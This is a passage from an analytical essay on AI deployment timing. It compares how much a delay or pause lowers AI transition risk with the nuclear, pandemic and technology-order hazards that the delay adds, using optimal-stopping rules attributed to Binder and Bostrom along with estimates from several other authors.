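Half speed is the safest here. If the step risk were 0.1 percent, today's speed would be the safest. The claim that the best speed is above zero therefore rules out stopping for good, but it doesn't settle whether the world is now moving too fast.

### Risk removed against risk added

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, by Stephen McAleese, estimates that a one-year delay removes about 1 percentage point of AI risk and adds about 0.003 points, the yearly total for the main state risks. By these estimates, the delay removes more than 300 times as much risk as it adds.

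The estimate of state risk leaves out engineered pandemics, but including them does not change the conclusion. After allowing for the protective share, the central nuclear and pandemic paths add 0.0125 percentage points of risk over a delay from 2030 to 2035, or 0.0025 a year. The high paths add about 0.14 points, or 0.027 a year. Even the customary estimate of 0.1 percent a year, with a protective share of 1, is a tenth of the reduction in risk McAleese expects.

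The conclusion is much more sensitive to how much a year of delay lowers AI risk. If it lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, delay looks worthwhile on all these paths. If it lowers the risk by 0.01 points, delay is worthwhile on the central paths and harmful on the high ones. Nobody has measured this reduction, and it cannot stay at 1 point a year for long. If AI risk starts at 10 percent, ten years of such reductions would eliminate it, and progress would probably slow well before then.

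The benefits of a delay need to be counted the same way as its hazards. Safety work that researchers would have finished before AI arrived even without a delay is not a benefit of the delay.

### Which dangerous technology comes first

McAleese's state risks build up gradually, but a delay can also let another dangerous technology arrive before AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that it would be better for superintelligence to come first. Safe superintelligence could protect people from, say, self-replicating nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to protect them from superintelligence.

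Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity's future when it arrives, and nanotechnology has a 5 percent chance. If AI comes first and safe AI removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has a 90 percent chance of getting through both. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent. A delay that reverses the order without making AI safer lowers the chance of getting through both by 4.5 percentage points. To offset this, the delay would have to cut AI risk from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent.

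Whether a delay has this effect depends on the dates. Suppose a slowdown moves AI from 2030 to 2035 and changes nothing else. If nanotechnology arrives in 2028, people face it without AI's help with or without the delay, so the delay adds no step risk. If it arrives in 2040, AI comes first either way, and the delay again adds none. If it arrives between 2030 and 2035, the delay exposes people to a step risk that AI would have removed.

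A slowdown that delays all technology by five years keeps the order of arrival the same. If AI was due in 2030 and nanotechnology in 2033, they would arrive in 2035 and 2038, still three years apart. Pausing AI alone could have the same effect if nobody can develop nanotechnology without advanced AI. Some of the technologies people worry about most may depend on advanced AI in this way.

Reversing the order changes the total risk only if one technology alters the danger of the other. If safe AI could not reduce the danger from nanotechnology, the chance of surviving both would be 85.5 percent in either order. If safe AI could remove 40 percent of that danger, reversing the order would lower the chance of survival by 1.8 points instead of 4.5. Some technologies might even be better to develop before AI, such as reliable ways to verify that other countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

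A technology may also remain dangerous after its invention. The world survived the invention of nuclear weapons in 1945 but has faced the risk of nuclear war ever since. If a delay lets a similar technology arrive in 2033, the delay adds both the danger of the invention itself and the yearly hazard from then until 2035.

Nobody knows when future inventions will arrive, so an estimate has to use probabilities. If there is a 5 percent chance that a technology like this arrives during the five-year window, the expected added hazard is 5 percent of 4.5 points, or about 0.2 points. That is about eighteen times the 0.0125 points from the central nuclear and pandemic paths. The inputs are guesses, but Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks, spread evenly over the century, gives a similar 0.17 percent for five years. That is likely too high for the early 2030s, because much of his total probably belongs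 to later decades. The order of arrival may still be the largest part of the hazard a short delay adds, but it has the least evidence behind it.

The pandemic figures already include mirror bacteria, which are possible from 2034 on the high path. An estimator who uses those figures should not add a separate step for mirror bacteria.

### AI models already in use

People keep their existing AI models during a pause in training. As Gan notes, a pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard from those models continues. That state hazard may even grow, because developers cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and users will find new ways to apply it as computing gets cheaper. Companies outside the pause can also build models as strong as those the leading companies had when they stopped.

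Without the pause, however, companies would have released stronger models in the last years before advanced AI, and some people would have misused them. An estimate of the hazard the pause adds should subtract the danger from that misuse.

Suppose a pause begins in 2028 and moves advanced AI from 2030 to 2035. Without the pause, misuse of AI models adds 10 in a million to the existential hazard in 2028 and 20 in a million in 2029, a total of 30, and safe AI then removes the danger. With the pause, no stronger models appear, but existing ones spread, so the hazard from misuse rises by 2 in a million each year, from 10 in 2028 to 22 in 2034, for a total of 112. The delay adds the difference, 82 in a million, or about 0.008 percentage points. Counting all 112 would overstate the hazard the delay adds by more than a third.

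The pandemic paths for 2027 to 2047 already include help from AI models that are available now. An estimator who starts from those paths should add only the further spread of these models that the paths leave out. The estimator should subtract the danger that stronger models would have posed without the pause only if the estimate of AI risk doesn't already subtract it.

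## Deciding how long to wait when the background hazard is changing

Extending a delay is worthwhile as long as another year reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in risk from other catastrophes. Binder's 2021 model uses this idea to derive a rule for when to deploy a superintelligence. The model assumes that people could build and deploy one whenever they chose, that a safe one would end every other threat, and that an unsafe one would end humanity. The only goal is to maximise the chance of eventually having a safe superintelligence, so getting one in 2130 is as good as getting one in 2030.

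### The best date when the hazard is flat

To reach the good outcome, humanity has to survive until the system is deployed, and the system then has to be safe. The chance of success is the product of the two:

chance of success = exp(-H) × (1 - r)

Let H be the cumulative background hazard up to the deployment date, and r the AI transition risk on that date. Suppose r is 20 percent today and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year, so after t years it is 0.2 × exp(-0.1 × t). After one year r is 18.1 percent, and the chance of a safe transition has risen from 80 to 81.9 percent, a proportional gain of 2.4 percent. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, waiting that year adds 0.001 to H and lowers the chance of reaching deployment by about 0.1 percent, so the gain is about 24 times the loss.

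The gain shrinks every year because there is less AI risk left to remove. As Bostrom summarises Binder's result, the best date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If k is the rate at which the transition risk falls and h is the background hazard, waiting pays while:

k × r / (1 - r) > h

The transition risk r falls by k × r a year, which raises the chance of a safe transition by a proportion of k × r / (1 - r). Setting this gain equal to the background hazard h gives the transition risk at which to deploy, h / (h + k). With k at 0.1 and h at 0.001, this threshold is about 1 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent takes 30 years to fall that far. Waiting until then gives a 96 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent for deploying at once.

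The threshold for deployment does not depend on the starting risk. Someone who puts today's AI risk at 50 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent should both deploy when it falls to 1 percent, but the first will wait about nine years longer.

When the protective share is below 1, the rule should use that share times h. A share of 0.6 lowers the threshold to 0.6 percent and lengthens the wait from 30 to 35 years.

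The best wait depends even more on how fast safety improves, but it does not steadily lengthen or shorten as that rate changes. If the transition risk fell at a rate of 0.5 a year, the best wait would be nine years, because the safety work would soon be done. At 0.01 a year, it would be 79 years. Below about 0.004 a year, immediate deployment would be best, since even the first year of waiting would add more risk than it removed.

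If the background hazard stays above some fixed positive level, never deploying AI makes catastrophe certain in the long run, so deploying it at some point is better, however dangerous it is. The background hazard also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. At a flat 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a non-AI catastrophe reaches 20 percent after 223 years, so no longer delay could beat deploying today at 20 percent risk, even if AI became perfectly safe in the meantime.

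A government may want to deploy earlier than this rule advises. If it fears that a war will destroy the country, it might put its own yearly hazard at 1 percent, which would make its threshold for deployment a 9 percent risk from AI instead of 1 percent. Binder worried that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, by making AI safe enough for such a government to deploy but still too dangerous for humanity as a whole. That danger is greatest if the risk would otherwise have stayed above the government's threshold for a long time. If its own researchers were about to reduce the risk to 9 percent anyway, the government would have deployed at about that level without the technique.

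### Hazards that rise, fall or jump

The rule still works when the hazard changes, as long as h is the hazard at the time the rule is applied. The table shows the results for the four hazard paths from the earlier delay calculation. All start at 0.1 percent a year, with a protective share of 1. The transition risk again starts at 20 percent and falls at 0.1 a year.

| Hazard path | Best wait, years | AI risk at deployment, % | Chance of success, % |
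|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30 | 1.0 | 96.1 |
| Doubling every ten years | 18 | 3.3 | 93.3 |
| Halving every ten years | 98 | 0.001 | 98.6 |
| Flat, then ten times higher after year five | 8 | 9.1 | 87.9 |

The best wait ranges from 8 years to 98, but the 68-year gap between 30 and 98 matters much less than its size suggests. On the halving path, deploying after 50 years gives a 98.5 percent chance of success, 0.1 percentage points below the maximum. By then both the AI risk and the background hazard are tiny, so the exact deployment date makes little difference.

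Waiting too long when the hazard is rising does more damage than stopping too early when it is flat. A 30-year wait gives a 96.1 percent chance of success if the hazard is flat but only 89.5 percent if it is doubling, which is 3.8 points lower than an 18-year wait would give. Waiting only 18 years when the hazard is flat lowers the chance by 1.1 points. If doubling and halving were equally likely and people had to fix the date today, the best wait would be about 22 years. They don't have to fix it today, so it is better to keep checking the hazard and stop waiting when the stopping rule is met.

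The hazard's path matters more if safety progress is slow. When the transition risk falls at only 0.01 a year, the best wait is 79 years on the flat path and 11 years on the doubling path. Slow progress makes each year's gain small, so a modest rise in the hazard is enough to cancel it.

If the hazard falls faster than the transition risk, the condition for deploying is never met, because the proportional gain from waiting shrinks towards zero more slowly than the hazard does. For a transition risk that falls at a proportional rate of 0.1 a year, the hazard would have to halve in less than about seven years. Following the rule literally would then mean waiting forever to remove AI risks of one in a million, then one in a billion.

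This conclusion depends on the hazard falling to zero, which it can't do. Even if every human-made hazard soon vanished, asteroids and supervolcanoes would still pose a risk of about 0.0001 percent a year, and the rule would give a wait of about 99 years. The model also leaves out the enormous benefits of safe AI, which would probably justify ending the wait long before then.

### Waiting through a temporary peak

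Binder's rule compares the gain from waiting now with the hazard now. If the hazard is high for only a short time, following the rule can lead people to deploy when they would do better to wait for the danger to pass.

Suppose that on the flat path, an international crisis raises the hazard to 1 percent a year for two years, starting in year ten. By then the AI risk has fallen to 7.4 percent, and another year of safety work adds about 0.8 percent to the chance of a safe transition. The hazard is higher than that, so people following the rule would deploy, with a 91.7 percent chance of success. If they wait instead, their chance drops to 91.2 percent by the end of the crisis but then recovers, reaching 94.4 percent by year 30.

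The two years of crisis add 1.8 percent to the cumulative hazard, but most of the remaining AI risk can be removed in the eighteen calm years that follow. The right comparison is therefore between the total gain and the total hazard over the whole period. From year ten to year thirty, the chance of a safe transition rises by a cumulative 6.6 percent, measured on the same scale as the hazard, while the cumulative hazard is 3.8 percent, so waiting is better. Deploying in year ten would be better only if the crisis lasted more than about five years.

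People in a crisis cannot know how long it will last. The Cuban missile crisis ended in two weeks and the Cold War lasted more than forty years, but nobody in 1962 could have known whether the danger they faced would last weeks or decades. A decision to wait can be reversed next month but a decision to deploy AI cannot be undone, which is a reason to wait for some time before treating a new peak in hazard as permanent. This argument is weaker if the high hazard comes from something that will not go away, such as cheap tools for making pathogens.

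A peak could also be a reason to deploy before it begins. Suppose people know that the hazard will jump next year and stay high. Waiting through this year is still worthwhile because the hazard is low, but if it will jump high enough, they should deploy just as the jump begins. In practice they would need to deploy earlier, because AI's protection takes time to work.

### Counting only people alive today

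Bostrom's 2026 model has the same structure, but he uses it to find the launch date that gives existing people the most expected years of life. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work. As before, the annual death rate is 1 in 40 without superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch, which is roughly the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. An unsuccessful launch kills everyone.

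The threshold in this model is nearly the same as in Binder's, with ordinary mortality in place of the background hazard. For a hazard of 2.5 percent a year and a transition risk falling at 0.1 a year, Binder's formula gives 0.025 / 0.125, or 20 percent. Someone who cares only about existing people would therefore accept a 20 percent AI risk today. Bostrom's calculation, with the AI risk falling by 10 percent a year, gives a wait of 8.1 months. When the only goal was to avoid existential catastrophe, the wait was 30 years for the same AI risk and nearly the same rate of safety progress.

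In his model, ordinary deaths are 25 times as frequent as deaths from a 0.1 percent extinction hazard. Adding that hazard to his mortality rate shortens the wait from 8.1 months to about 4.4. Doubling the hazard to 0.2 percent, which takes a decade on the doubling path, shortens the wait by only a few more months, to less than one month. A 3 percent yearly discount on the value of future life has a larger effect, lengthening the wait to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life that AI might bring count for less.

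The 2.5 percent rate is too high for a short delay, though, because it treats people as equally likely to die at every age. Only about 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, because most are far from old age. The rate among people now alive will rise as they grow older, so 1 percent is a reasonable figure for the next decade. With 1 percent in place of 2.5, the formula gives a wait of about eight and a half years instead of eight months. The 0.1 percent extinction hazard is then a tenth as large as ordinary mortality, and adding it shortens the wait by nearly a year, so the background hazard is not quite negligible even on this narrow view of whose interests count.

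Bostrom also tests what happens if mortality changes when AI becomes available but before anyone deploys it. In one test, the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year, perhaps because of a medical breakthrough, and the best pause becomes longer, though not dramatically. In another, the death rate doubles to 1 in 20 a year, and the best pause becomes modestly shorter.

His simpler formula shows how large the effect is when safety improves at a steady pace. Suppose the AI risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, and people discount the future at 3 percent a year. The best wait is then 6.7 years at present mortality, about 14 years if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400, and 3.4 years if today's rate doubled.

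The shifts are smaller in his full test because he assumes that most safety progress comes early in the pause, when researchers can first study the finished system. After a year or so, there is less to gain from waiting, whatever the death rate. Discounting at 3 percent a year also limits the effect, because it makes people impatient to launch even when most of the danger of dying is removed. At 1.5 percent, the best pauses are longer, especially when the AI risk is still high after several years of work.

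These tests are of little use for judging how a change in the existential hazard would affect the best pause, even though extinction would also kill everyone now alive. Raising the death rate from 2.5 to 5 percent a year adds 25 times the customary existential hazard. That increase has only a modest effect on the best pause, so doubling the existential hazard would have almost none in the same model.

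### Counting future generations

If future generations matter as much as people alive today, ordinary deaths hardly affect the calculation, because they barely change how many people will live in later centuries.

Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. Since 62 million people die in a year, on this view a year's ordinary deaths matter less than that reduction in risk. The central nuclear and pandemic paths add about 2,000 times that much existential risk in a single year of delay.

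Haggstrom objects to an analysis that leaves out future people. He argues that existing people care about what happens after they die, so a calculation based on their years of life does not represent even their own preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, let alone a 20 or 95 percent chance. He would also want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. Defenders of the narrower analysis answer that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations, and that working out what a moral view implies does not commit anyone to it.

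Most people probably hold a view somewhere in between, and even a small concern for the future greatly changes how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, with an AI risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years of life for later generations could wait about eleven years instead of eight months. The AI risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

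Future generations dominate the calculation most clearly if humanity would last a very long time after safe AI arrived. *Summary* reports Thorstad's argument that reducing existential risk is worth less when the risk remains high afterwards. If a hazard of 0.1 percent a year continued after AI arrived, humanity would survive for another 1,000 years on average, or roughly a dozen lifetimes. People alive today would then be a noticeable fraction of everyone at stake, and their deaths would matter to the decision. A protective share close to 1 lengthens the future and strengthens the case for putting existential risk first.

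### The cut in AI risk that pays for a delay

The nuclear and pandemic paths can now be combined to find how much safer a delay has to make AI. If the transition risk without a delay is r, the delay breaks even when it lowers that risk by:

cut needed = (1 - r) × (exp(added hazard) - 1)

For small hazards, this roughly equals the added hazard times the chance of a safe transition. The table assumes that AI would otherwise arrive at the start of 2027, when the paths begin, with a transition risk of 20 percent. It also assumes, as before, that safe AI removes 30 percent of the nuclear hazard and 80 percent of the hazard from pandemics and mirror bacteria. The cuts are in percentage points.

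| Assumption | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low paths | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Central paths | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| High paths | 0.009 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| Weighted average of the three | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Flat 0.1 percent a year, protective share of 1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Existing people only, 2.5 percent mortality | 2.0 | 10 | No cut is enough |

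On the central paths, a five-year delay offsets the added background risk if it lowers the AI risk from 20 percent to 19.991 percent. On the high paths, the AI risk has to fall to 19.93 percent for a five-year delay and 18.8 percent for a twenty-year delay. The weighted average gives half the weight to the central paths and a quarter to each of the others, as in the earlier totals.

The last row uses Bostrom's mortality figures without discounting and leaves out existential hazards. To break even, a one-year delay then needs a cut in AI risk more than a thousand times as large as on the central paths. Even if waiting made AI perfectly safe, a delay of more than about nine years would do existing people more harm than good. The choice of whose interests count therefore changes the break-even point far more than the choice between the central and high paths.

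Pandemics account for nearly four fifths of the gap between the low and high paths for delays of one and five years, and nuclear war accounts for the rest. For a twenty-year delay, ordinary pandemics account for about half of the gap, mirror bacteria for a bit over a third and nuclear war for an eighth. If safe AI could remove 80 percent of the nuclear hazard instead of 30, nuclear war would matter more, but it would still make up only about a quarter of the twenty-year total on the high paths.

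If the high paths stayed at their 2027 levels, the total for one year would fall by a tenth, but the total for twenty years would fall by about 86 percent. For a one-year delay, it is therefore more useful to know how dangerous engineered pandemics are now, and for a twenty-year delay, whether small groups will gain the ability to cause them and when anyone could make mirror bacteria.

The table pairs the low nuclear path with the low pandemic path, and pairs the other paths the same way. The two hazards may not rise and fall together, so the high row represents an unlucky combination. If each high path had a one-in-four chance and they were independent, both would occur one time in sixteen. The pairing does not noticeably change the weighted average, because the expected hazards add.

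Every row except the flat one leaves out the risk from unforeseen technologies. If Ord's estimate of that risk is spread evenly over a century, it would by itself require a cut of up to 0.03 points for a one-year delay, 0.14 for five years and 0.5 for twenty. For the two shorter delays, this is more than the high paths require. An even spread probably overstates the risk for a delay that starts in 2027, but omitting the risk altogether could make the cut required for a short delay look several times smaller than it is. Better defences against pandemics would lower the figures in the low, central and high rows.

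If AI risk falls at a rate of 0.1 a year, as in the earlier examples, delays of one, five and twenty years cut it by 1.9, 7.9 and 17.3 points. Each far exceeds the cut needed on the high paths. McAleese's estimate of 1 point a year is also larger than every figure in the low, central and high rows. But these are guesses about safety research, and a delay can make AI more dangerous. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen, including development moving to less careful countries or into military programmes, and faster chips accumulating during a pause and leading to a sudden leap when it ends. If a delay has a one-in-ten chance of raising AI risk by 1 point, the expected increase is 0.1 points, which is more than the central nuclear and pandemic hazards add over twenty years.

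Breaking even shows only that a delay is better than none. To find the best length, the estimator has to apply Binder's rule to each further year. On the high paths, waiting adds hazard at 0.18 percent a year by the start of 2047. If the AI risk has been falling at a rate of 0.1 a year, it is then 2.7 percent, and another year of safety work still improves the chance of a safe transition by 0.28 percent. That is more than the added hazard, so under the rule it is worth continuing to wait. If the AI risk falls at a rate of only 0.001 a year, or 0.02 percentage points in the first year, the first year of waiting is still worthwhile on the high paths, but by early 2032 the hazard added by each extra year exceeds the gain. On the central paths, with the same slow progress, waiting is still worthwhile in 2047.
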